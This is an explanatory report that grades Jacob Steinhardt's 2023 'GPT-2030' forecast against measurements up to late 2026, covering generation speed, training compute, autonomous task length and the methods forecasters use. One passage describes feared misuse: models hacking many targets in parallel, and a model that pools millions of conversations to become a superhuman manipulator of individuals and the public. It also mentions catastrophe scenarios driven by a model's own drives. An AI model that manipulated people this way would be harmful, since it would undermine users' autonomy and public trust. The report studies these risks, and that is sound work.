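# Projections of 2030-era language model capabilities and how they have tracked so far

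## What the 2023 forecast said about language models in 2030

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. With further training, it can also answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. The best-known examples come from the American company OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the model GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4's abilities surprised many people. In June 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published a forecast that he hoped would make future advances less surprising.

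In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) described GPT-2030, a hypothetical leading model of 2030. He expected it to think about five times as fast as a person, run in very many copies at once, pool what the copies learn, and beat people at programming, hacking and mathematics. About half the time between his post and the start of 2030 has passed.

### Tokens, weights and the cost of running a model

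A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Steinhardt counted a token as three quarters of a word. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it writes. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Inference means using the trained model. A forward pass is one run of the model's whole computation, and each forward pass produces one token when the model writes.

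Engineers measure the computation used to train and run models in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or multiplication. By Steinhardt's figures, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ for a forward pass, which generates one token. Training therefore took nearly a trillion times as much computation as generating one token. Much of the forecast is based on that ratio, because a company with enough machines to train a model also has enough to run a great many copies of it. Making the copies takes almost no effort, since a model is only a file of weights and the code that runs them.

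### Why he extrapolated

Steinhardt had worked on measuring AI progress for some years. He is now an associate professor of statistics at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce, according to the Hertz Foundation's profile *Jacob Steinhardt*. A biography of the same title from LawZero, an AI safety organisation, describes Transluce as a non-profit that builds tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. It also credits him with designing MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

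In August 2021, Steinhardt's group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks over the following years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a collection of mathematics competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to be 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges. Steinhardt had done no better, having found even their longer-range prediction for MATH, a little over 50% by 2025, startlingly high. He gave a talk about the episode, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

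He thought people forecast by looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvements seem reasonable. He called this a zeroth-order forecast and expected it to be too low in a fast-moving field. He proposed making a first-order forecast instead, by measuring how fast a quantity has been changing, carrying that rate forward, and then adjusting for any reasons to expect a slowdown or speed-up.

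A measured rate of progress can also be misleading. The 50.3% on MATH came from a single Google model, Minerva, whose results appeared on the day the 2022 forecasts closed. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate and the apparent rate of progress would have been much lower. Progress was slower than expected on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures, where the forecasters predicted 70.4% and the field reached 66.6%.

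OpenAI had just given extrapolation some support in a narrower case. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But OpenAI knew how much computation GPT-4 would get. Steinhardt had to guess how much computation developers would use in 2030, and then what skills would result, which is the harder step. OpenAI itself cautioned that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

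Steinhardt based his estimate of training computation in 2030 on two projections. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted trends to more than 500 earlier models and projected 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The other projection, about twenty times lower, came from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probabilities for future events into a crowd forecast. Steinhardt chose a figure between the two, 10²⁸ FLOP, which is about 33,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3. He also used several Metaculus forecasts of when AI might reach specific milestones in programming and mathematics.

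Metaculus turned out to be a fair choice, at least for short-range forecasts. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores a year ahead, and he graded his predictions in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, at the 66th. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU for the second year running. Steinhardt pointed out that two results are a small sample. The forecasts also covered only one year, while 2030 was nearly seven years away.

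### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

The forecast started from GPT-4, which was strong at exams and weak at much else. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly. It solved 67% of the short Python exercises in the HumanEval benchmark but only 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, and its rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces was below the 5th percentile of human contestants. It also made up facts. According to OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-4*, the model could take in 8,192 tokens at once (32,768 for a few customers), knew little of events after September 2021, and did not learn from its experience. The public could not yet give it images. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training computation, so any figure for what it cost to train or run, including Steinhardt's, is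 an outside estimate.

### The claims

Several of the claims use a common measure of human thought. Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. A human-equivalent year is the amount a person would think in a year at that rate without stopping, roughly 263 million tokens. The claims he quantified are listed below, alongside his view of the models of 2023.

| Quantity | Models of 2023 | GPT-2030, central estimate | Range |
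|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one copy, against human thinking | about 1× (GPT-4) | 5× | 0.5× to 20× |
| Speed at extra cost | no figure | 125× | none |
| Work that the training computation could pay for | 130,000 human-equivalent years (GPT-4, a guess) | 1.8 million human-equivalent years | 0.4 to 10 million |
| Pooled learning in one day | 125 human-equivalent years (GPT-4, a guess) | 2,500 human-equivalent years | none |
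| Work before outside correction | a few thousand tokens of reasoning | several human-equivalent days | none |

The forecaster thought companies would offer the model at 5× speed by default. A company could make it faster by spreading each copy over more chips. He estimated that a 25-fold gain would bring the speed to 125× but cut the company's total output by four fifths.

The 1.8 million years refer to the amount of work. Steinhardt wrote that if each copy runs at five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. He also wrote that at 125 times human speed, 360,000 copies could each do a year's work in three days. Tom Davidson, another forecaster of AI progress, caught a mistake in the second example. Under Steinhardt's own rule for trading output against speed, there would be 14,400 copies.

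The forecast also included pooled learning, in which every copy of a model gains from what the others learn. Because all copies have the same weights, a central computer can average the changes that each copy's conversations produce and send the result back to all of them. A million copies learning for one day would gather a million days of experience, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500 years. He credited the argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

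The 2023 forecast made bolder and less numerical predictions about skills. It predicted that GPT-2030 would be superhuman at programming, hacking, mathematics, recalling facts and finding patterns in very large collections of text, and possibly at protein engineering. For mathematics, it proposed a test in which the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego would be given five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. It put a 50% chance on GPT-2030 proving more of them than the median professor, and in less than the median time. This test sets a lower standard for grading "superhuman" than the word suggests, since the model would only have to beat a typical professional at well-posed problems, and the forecast gave it an even chance of failing.

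He also expected developers to train models on kinds of data that people have little intuition for, such as molecular structures, network traffic, machine code, astronomical images and brain scans. A model might understand stars or genes better than any person but still do badly at simple physical tasks. He thought robotics would progress more slowly, because data from the physical world costs more to collect and evolution has made people good at handling objects. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a detailed model Ferrari on its own.

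### How sure he was

The ranges in the table run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Steinhardt's beliefs, so even if he had judged his uncertainty perfectly, the true value should fall outside a range half the time. For instance, he gave a 25% chance that the models of 2030 would write at less than half the human thinking rate. He added that the ranges were probably too narrow, because he had worked out one main line of development and had not allowed for possibilities he hadn't thought of.

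A result outside the forecast's ranges would be weak evidence against it, but a result inside them wouldn't support it much either, because the ranges span a factor of 40 for speed and 25 for total work. Grading the central estimates is more informative.

The forecast's claims are not equally well supported, because the first-order method that opens the post applies fully to only some of them. He based his estimate of total work on a formula and a trend. For speed, he spent more than ten hours with data on model sizes and chips and was still, he wrote, very uncertain which way the competing trends would go. His factor of five is a judgement about how fast users would want a model to be. He called his figure for how long a model could work unaided a very rough guess, and it had no trend behind it.

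Some readers argued that transformers, the type of neural network behind current models, tend to learn shortcuts for problems with many steps instead of the general procedure, and that more data and computation would not fix this. If so, models in 2030 could be as fast and numerous as forecast but lack the superhuman skills. Other readers thought the forecast was too slow. They argued that if GPT-2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a 2027 model should already speed it up a good deal, and the abilities on Steinhardt's list would arrive before 2030. Steinhardt granted that deep learning might fall short of people in some domains, but he made no explicit allowance for AI speeding up its own development.

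He still stood by the general picture. The listed properties were his median prediction, and he doubted that GPT-2030 would be "GPT-4 but a bit better".

### What would hold such a model back, and what he feared

It is tempting to read 1.8 million years of work as 1.8 million extra employees. Steinhardt gave three reasons not to.

The first limit was uneven skill. Language models fail at some things that people find easy and master others that people find hard, so he preferred to speak of a sped-up worker with an odd set of abilities rather than a sped-up human. The second was that experiments take time and money. A simulated chemist who thinks at five times human speed still has to wait for the reaction to finish, and someone has to pay for the laboratory. He considered the last limit, autonomy, a main bottleneck. Models in 2023 could reason for a few thousand tokens before they stopped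 producing anything useful. If GPT-2030 ran at five times human speed and could keep going for several human-equivalent days, a person would still have to step in every several hours.

Given these limits, Steinhardt expected the model to matter most in tasks that suit its skills, need only data that can be collected quickly, and either break into reliable small steps or allow an automatic check on the result. Mathematics fits well because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. He estimated that the United States had only about 3,000 mathematicians, and he thought GPT-2030 could produce at least ten times the profession's yearly output every few days. Machine-learning research fits in part. He expected the model to write the code, run the experiments and draft the results while people chose the questions and judged the answers, so a graduate student in 2030 might have the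 resources that a professor with several strong students had in 2023. He also expected faster progress in the parts of social science where most of the labour goes into finding and labelling sources.

Hacking, the first of the two misuses he feared, meets the same conditions. Searching a given target for a given type of weakness is a small, well-defined task, and an attacker can usually tell immediately whether a break-in worked. A model could practise on open-source software before touching anyone else's system, then attack many targets in parallel.

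The second was manipulation. A model talking with a million people at once gathers a million hours of experience, or 114 years, every hour. Con artists get good by practising on hundreds of victims. A model that pooled what it learned from millions of conversations could, on this argument, become far better than any of them at manipulating individuals in a chat and at writing news articles to sway the public.

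The post dealt with harm that people might do with such a model. In later essays, Steinhardt turned to unwanted drives in the model itself. One of these essays, *GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives*, describes four disaster scenarios involving GPT-2030. He considered none of them likely as written. In working through the details, he found the hacking and bioweapons scenarios harder to carry out than he had expected, and he moderately lowered his estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

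## Turning the forecast into claims that can be graded early

Steinhardt's forecast is for 2030, so in December 2026 a grader can only check whether each quantity is changing fast enough to reach its predicted value by then. That takes some preparation, because the post is an essay rather than a list of bets.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has workable rules for writing checkable predictions. Each prediction specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline, and nobody edits the wording after publication. Grading still requires judgement. The report's team graded ten of its own predictions from 2025 and counted two hits, three misses and five partial hits.

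### Splitting the text into claims

A claim needs a number, a date and a measurable proxy for what it describes. For "five times as fast as a person", the proxy is the speed at which a leading model delivers tokens to one user, divided by the human thinking rate of 500 tokens a minute.

Whether a forecast is graded true or false can depend on the measure used. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of AI forecasts, marks this false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Amodei hadn't said how to measure the 90%, so a grader who counted lines might have reached a different verdict.

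"Superhuman" has the same problem unless the comparison group is specified. Steinhardt could cite a study in which GPT-4 beat a strong human baseline on LeetCode problems, but the same model ranked near the bottom on Codeforces. His mathematics test avoids this problem by naming the median professor in one department as the comparison. He named no group for programming or hacking, so a grader has to choose one and state the choice before looking at the results.

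Some of the forecast's premises can be checked early, without extrapolation. Steinhardt cited Metaculus forecasts of 92% on MATH by 2025, 80% on a set of hard programming problems called APPS in 2027, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028. Other claims are hard to grade at any date. For example, neither outcome would prove his 40% probability for the model Ferrari wrong.

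### Where each quantity should be by now

For a claim with a number in 2023 and another in 2030, the on-track value is the level the quantity should have reached if it grows at a constant rate:

on-track value = x₀ × (x_T / x₀)^s

Here x₀ is the starting level, x_T is the forecast level and s is the share of the time that has passed. Steinhardt measured GPT-4's speed in April 2023 and gave no month for 2030, so the middle of that year is a reasonable end point. By December 2026, 44 of the 87 months have passed, so s is about 0.506. Steinhardt forecast that generation speed would rise from 1 to 5 times the human thinking rate. Since 5 to the power 0.506 is about 2.3, the forecast implies a speed of about 2.3 times that rate in December 2026, or about 19 tokens a second.

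| Quantity | Spring 2023 | Forecast for 2030 | On-track value, December 2026 | Proxy | Main weakness of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation speed, against human thinking | 1× | 5× | 2.3× | Tokens a minute that one user receives from a leading model | Companies can trade speed against cost, and a token is not a fixed amount of thought |
| Training computation | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Outside estimates for the largest training run | Developers rarely publish the figure |
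| Length of task done without help | 3.5 minutes | 24 hours | 74 minutes | Time horizon at 50% success | Test tasks are tidier than real work, and half of the attempts fail |

Only the starting speed comes from Steinhardt. The training figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate, and the 3.5 minutes is a later measurement by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR expresses task length as the time a skilled person would need.

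The 24 hours in the last row is an interpretation of Steinhardt's "several human-equivalent days" as three eight-hour working days. He did not say how long a day was. If he meant days of unbroken thought, as in his human-equivalent year, three days would be 72 hours and the on-track value would rise to 128 minutes. The shorter reading fits better with his remark that a model running at five times human speed would need a person every several hours, because such a model would do 24 hours of human work in just under five hours and 72 hours of work in more than fourteen.

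Small changes to the dates matter less. Moving the end point to January 2030 raises the on-track task length to 92 minutes, and moving it to the end of that year lowers it to 60. The starting speed is also slightly uncertain, because GPT-4 had already reached about 1.4 times the human rate by the week of Steinhardt's post. Using that figure as the starting speed gives an on-track speed of 2.6 times the human rate.

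The assumption of constant growth matters far more. Under it, speed rises by about 25% a year, training computation multiplies by about 2.4 a year, and task length doubles every ten months. If the three quantities instead grew by equal amounts each month, they would now be at 3 times human speed, 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 12 hours, and that task length is ten times the value under constant growth. Constant growth is the natural choice for training computation because it is the only one of the three with a fitted trend. For speed and task length, a reading below the on-track value could mean that progress will come late, and a reading above it could mean that most of the progress has already happened.

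A single on-track value also looks more exact than the forecast was. Steinhardt's range for speed was 0.5× to 20×, which the formula converts to 0.7× to 4.6× for today. A measured 1.5× would therefore be below the central path but well within that range.

The formula doesn't suit test scores, because a score has a maximum. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, ran many models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. Together, the models solved 87% of the problems at least once. As a single model's score nears a ceiling like that, a large improvement can add only two points. Task length has no maximum, but a test still runs out of long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they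 improve.

A proxy can also stop tracking the claim while remaining easy to measure. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark the answer. He writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google point to much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply. If he is right, a model could pass the 74-minute mark on METR's tasks and still fall short of what Steinhardt meant by working unaided.

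### Measuring the pace of a forecast

A grader can also run the formula backwards to calculate the pace of progress from a measured speed. Suppose a model writes at 1.5 times human speed today. That is a quarter of the way from 1 to 5 on a logarithmic scale, and half the forecast period has passed, so progress would be at about 50% of the forecast pace.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a pace of this kind to grade AI 2027, the detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027 that the group published in April 2025. It estimates how fast events have moved along the scenario's path, where a pace of 1 means they are keeping up. For example, the scenario had a company reaching a market value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months, so its valuation moved at roughly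 a third of the scenario's pace.

Across all the quantitative predictions for 2025, the group put the pace at about 65%. Individual results varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario expected the best score to go from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- Most measures of computing power kept pace, though the group doubted that anyone had run a substantially larger training run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.
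- The speed-up that AI gives to AI software research was behind, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of what it had been at the start.

As that last result shows, a starting level that was too high can make any pace figure look slow, even when growth was as fast as predicted.

The overall percentage also depends on how the grader averages. The mean of all fifteen predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the predictions concerned computing power. To keep those from dominating, the group preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%. An error in the forecast can also change the grade, as happened with the scenario's published graph of task lengths. METR's measurements were moving at 66% of the pace predicted by the faulty curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the group's original model.

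In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as the working figure. Some of the rise may be because they dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the poor SWE-bench result. They then used the pace to estimate when AI would take over coding, which the scenario puts at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the pace, that takes 1.75 / 0.75, or 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027. The AI Futures Project calculated that a 60% pace would give early 2028.

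The calculation assumes that the pace will hold, and within three months there was reason to doubt it. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discussed a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario had not expected for another five months. In August, the closely related measure of research speed-up had been far behind most of the other measures.

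### Grading the reasons as well as the answer

An average pace doesn't show which parts of a forecast were wrong. Steinhardt's figure of 1.8 million human-equivalent years is essentially the computation spent on training divided by the computation needed to run the model. If a company used a hundredth of the training computation he forecast, and its model needed a hundredth of the computation he expected to run, his figure would still be exactly right. But both premises would be off by a factor of 100, so later forecasts built on them shouldn't be trusted.

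Steinhardt's speed forecast could also be right for the wrong reason, if models in 2030 write at 5× because the hardware can't do better and not because users have little use for more speed.

The opposite case, good premises and a bad answer, has already happened. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system, and Davidson later built on her approach. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But they expected better algorithms to bring gains of about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200%. He thinks that error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to throw off the whole estimate. Cotra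 had said that algorithms were the part she was least sure of. Someone who graded only her final date would have rejected two good premises along with the bad one.

### Which way forecasters err

AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred on most measures. The results were different for a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict several measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI scored the answers.

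| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
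| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. In their written explanations for Cybench, some people judged how hard the test felt instead of extrapolating its trend, the mistake Steinhardt had warned about. Others wrongly expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores. On RE-Bench, a few people predicted scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum.

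Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to assume that revenue would at most triple, which would give only $19.2 billion even from the correct baseline, but it grew about 4.8-fold in the year.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for hacking and 65% for autonomy, but only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Nobody could grade the question on persuasion, because OpenAI had removed the category from its framework. Long-range forecasts that rely on a measure a company can withdraw could become impossible to grade for the same reason.

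These forecasters guessed only about half the revenue, even though half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, were among the furthest below the outcome. AI experts were also too low, but by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. However, *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates a collection of predictions about 2025, most of which were too high. That collection is a convenience sample, and people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make statements that get noticed. Because forecasts have missed in both directions, a grader has no good reason to adjust all of Steinhardt's numbers up or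 down in advance.

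## Measuring generation speed against human thinking

Speed is the easiest of Steinhardt's numbers to check, because anyone with an account can time a model. Human thinking speed is harder to measure, because nobody can count the words in a thought directly, and the forecast's figure comes from people's reports of their own thinking.

### Where 380 words a minute comes from

In *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Korba (1990) had people solve verbal problems silently while electrodes recorded activity in their speech muscles. The participants then reported the clipped phrases they had thought and expanded them into full statements of how they had solved each problem. Steinhardt, who dates the paper to 2016, gives rates of about 380 words a minute for the clipped inner speech and about 4,200 for the expanded version.

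Steinhardt chose the lower figure because it was close to the rates at which people process language in other ways. People read about 300 words a minute, can understand speech at about 400, and speak at about 160. His figure of 500 tokens a minute, or 8.3 a second, equals about 375 words a minute at three quarters of a word per token.

With the higher figure, a person would think at 5,600 tokens a minute, and every multiple in the forecast would shrink elevenfold. GPT-4 would have started at a tenth of human speed or less, and a model at Steinhardt's "5×" would still run at less than half human speed.

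*The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016) gives some reason to doubt that people think in full sentences that quickly. In the study, 20 adults made up sentences silently and aloud, and timed themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster than the spoken ones, far below 4,200 words a minute. The two studies probably measured different things. Korba's larger number is roughly how many words it takes to spell out a thought afterwards, while Netsell and colleagues measured how fast people can pronounce sentences in their heads. Both studies relied on self-reports, and some adults say they have little or no inner speech.

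A model's written reasoning looks more like spelled-out thought, so each of its words may express less than a word of clipped human thought. Steinhardt made this point, and added that models also write things such as code, which people produce at far below their thinking speed. He also suspected that his conversion from words to tokens was off, and that a word takes 1.5 or even 2 tokens. At two tokens per word, a person would think at 760 tokens a minute, and GPT-4 would have started at about two thirds of human speed.

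These doubts affect what "five times as fast as a person" means, but they matter less for grading, because a grader can check the forecasts in tokens per second without settling how fast people think. The central forecast is about 42 tokens per second, the range runs from about 4 to 167, and the 125× option is about 1,040.

### Timing the models of 2023

Lev McKinney ran the speed tests for the forecast in April 2023. He asked each model to count from 1 to *n*, for values of *n* from 100 to 1,900, and cut it off after *n* tokens. The time for a reply has a fixed part, such as the delay on the network, and a part that grows with the length of the reply:

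time = a + b × n

Fitting a straight line to the measurements separates the delay (the intercept *a*) from the time per token (the slope *b*). Without this step, the delay would make a model look slower than it is, especially on short replies.

GPT-4 generated 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo generated 1,641. McKinney also timed a family of open models on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The largest, with 12 billion weights, generated 1,801 tokens a minute, and the smallest, with 70 million, generated 31,809. Within that family, a model *k* times larger was slower by a factor of about *k*^0.6. At that rate, a model ten times larger would be about four times slower, unless better chips or software made up the difference.

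A service can also slow down without any change of model. A reader commented under Steinhardt's post that OpenAI's speeds tend to fall in the months after a release. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote about 3,000 tokens a minute when it was new and later only about 1,200. Its initial speed was six times the human rate, so a leading model had briefly passed the forecast for 2030 within about five months of the post.

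### Leading models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, regularly measures the speed of the services that developers sell. In late November 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra* listed OpenAI's September flagship at 45 to 49 tokens a second, depending on how much effort the user asks for. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)* covers an Anthropic model from November 2025. Figures for the models in between come from other outlets, in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)* and *AI Model Comparison*.

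| Model | Tokens a second | Against human thinking | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 49 | 5.4× to 5.9× | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 6.3× | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.2 | 8.2× | *AI Model Comparison* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.8 | 5.5× | *AI Model Comparison* |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 64.3 | 7.7× | Dataconomy |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 to 68 | 8.0× to 8.2× | Artificial Analysis |

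All six readings are above the 5× that Steinhardt expected in 2030 and more than double the on-track value of 2.3×. Even by the slowest reading, speed rose from 1× to 5× in about half the forecast time.

The newer models in the table are no faster than the older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 is faster than Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.2 is faster than GPT-6 Astra. Speed seems to have risen early and then levelled off, so it would be a mistake to project 2030 speeds from a straight line through 2023 and 2026.

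Single speed measurements are also unreliable. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)* relayed an earlier speed of 46.8 tokens a second for a model that Artificial Analysis later listed at 67. The reported speed of Claude Opus 4.6 instead fell from the standard speed of 68.2 given in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, a February 2026 press report. A 40% gap in measured speed between two models therefore means little.

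Part of the variation may come from different definitions of speed. Artificial Analysis has counted the tokens that arrive per second after the reply begins, with a 10,000-token prompt, which is close to what McKinney measured. On other pages, Artificial Analysis divides the number of tokens by the total request time, including the wait before the first token, which gives a lower speed for the same model.

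Tokens per second also doesn't capture the time a model saves by writing less. In November, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored higher on OpenAI's in-house test of professional work with 22% fewer output tokens. If both models write at the same speed, the new one spends 22% less time writing.

### Small models, diffusion models and special chips

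Some products are many times faster than these, but most are not leading models. The first three rows and the last row below come from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)*, which reports measurements by Artificial Analysis from June 2026.

| Product | Why it is fast | Tokens a second | Against human thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Lighter model | 222 | 27× |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Lighter model | 317 | 38× |
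| gpt-oss-120b | Small open model | 358 | 43× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode | Special chips | up to 750 | up to 90× |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Smaller model on special chips | over 1,000 | over 120× |
| Mercury 2 | Diffusion model | 1,075 | 129× |

A diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and refines them together, so it doesn't need a separate forward pass for each token. Mercury 2 is the only product in the table with a measured speed above 125×. But Steinhardt's forecast was for a leading model, and weaker models were already fast in 2023, when McKinney's smallest model generated text at 64 times the human rate.

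Ultrafast mode is more relevant because GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most capable public model when the company announced the mode in August 2026. It runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a dinner plate. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says it is up to 14 times faster than the standard service. Its maximum of 750 tokens a second therefore implies a standard speed of about 54, which fits the independent readings for similar models. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) claims that the extra speed does not reduce quality, and says that only selected customers have access at first. Both companies are describing a product they sell.

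### Why more speed costs more

A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can multiply anything by them. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second, usually limits how fast a model writes. Steinhardt's earlier post *How fast can we perform a forward pass* works through the example of a small network with 16 layers and half a gigabyte of weights. An A100 chip needs about 330 microseconds (millionths of a second) to fetch the weights, but only 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

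Companies avoid this waste by batching, which means fetching the weights once and using them for many users' next tokens. With 256 users, fetching the weights takes 350 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 400. Total output rises more than 200-fold, and each user waits only slightly longer for a token.

Batching makes tokens cheap but not fast. To make them fast, a company can cut each matrix of weights into square blocks and give each chip one block. Suppose a block has *m* rows and *m* columns and the batch contains *m* users. Each chip then performs 2*m*³ operations and moves 6*m*² bytes. If it can do *C* operations and move *M* bytes a second, the two jobs take:

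arithmetic time = 2m³ / C

memory time = 6m² / M

The two times are equal when *m* = 3*C*/*M*, which is the smallest block that keeps the chip fully busy. (Steinhardt's full formula also covers the network between machines, which can set a tighter limit.)

If the block's sides and the batch both shrink by a factor of *k*, memory becomes the limit. Memory time falls by a factor of *k*², so each user gets tokens *k*² times faster. But the smaller blocks require *k*² times as many chips, which together serve only 1/*k* as many users. The number of users per chip therefore falls by a factor of *k*³. Since each user gets tokens only *k*² times faster, output per chip falls by a factor of *k*.

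In Steinhardt's 125× option, *k* is 5, so a company gives up 125 copies at ordinary speed to run one copy 25 times faster.

The rule stops working when the blocks get very small, because every multiplication has a delay of one or two microseconds, however small it is. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla needs about 160 multiplications in a row for each token. At 1,040 tokens a second, each must take no more than about 6 microseconds, which is tight but possible. Steinhardt calculated that a good cluster of A100s could run Chinchilla at 0.7 milliseconds a token, or about 1,400 tokens a second.

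*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a much lower estimate of 50 tokens a second. It puts the minimum time for a multiplication that uses the hardware efficiently at about 100 microseconds, which comes to 20 milliseconds a token for a model with 100 layers and two multiplications in each. The estimates seem to differ mainly because Steinhardt divides each multiplication among hundreds of chips. Standard speeds in 2026 are much closer to 50 tokens a second than to 1,400, which suggests that companies do not normally split their models nearly that finely.

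A model also has to look back over the text so far, and batching doesn't help with that part because each user's text is different. Steinhardt thought engineers could either reduce this overhead or accept partly idle chips, in which case the company has already made part of the trade. Changes in chip design also complicate the rule. From one generation of Nvidia chips to the next, arithmetic speed has mostly grown faster than memory bandwidth, and Steinhardt found that this has tended to lower the speed a finely split model can reach without wasting arithmetic.

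### Testing the rule on a price list

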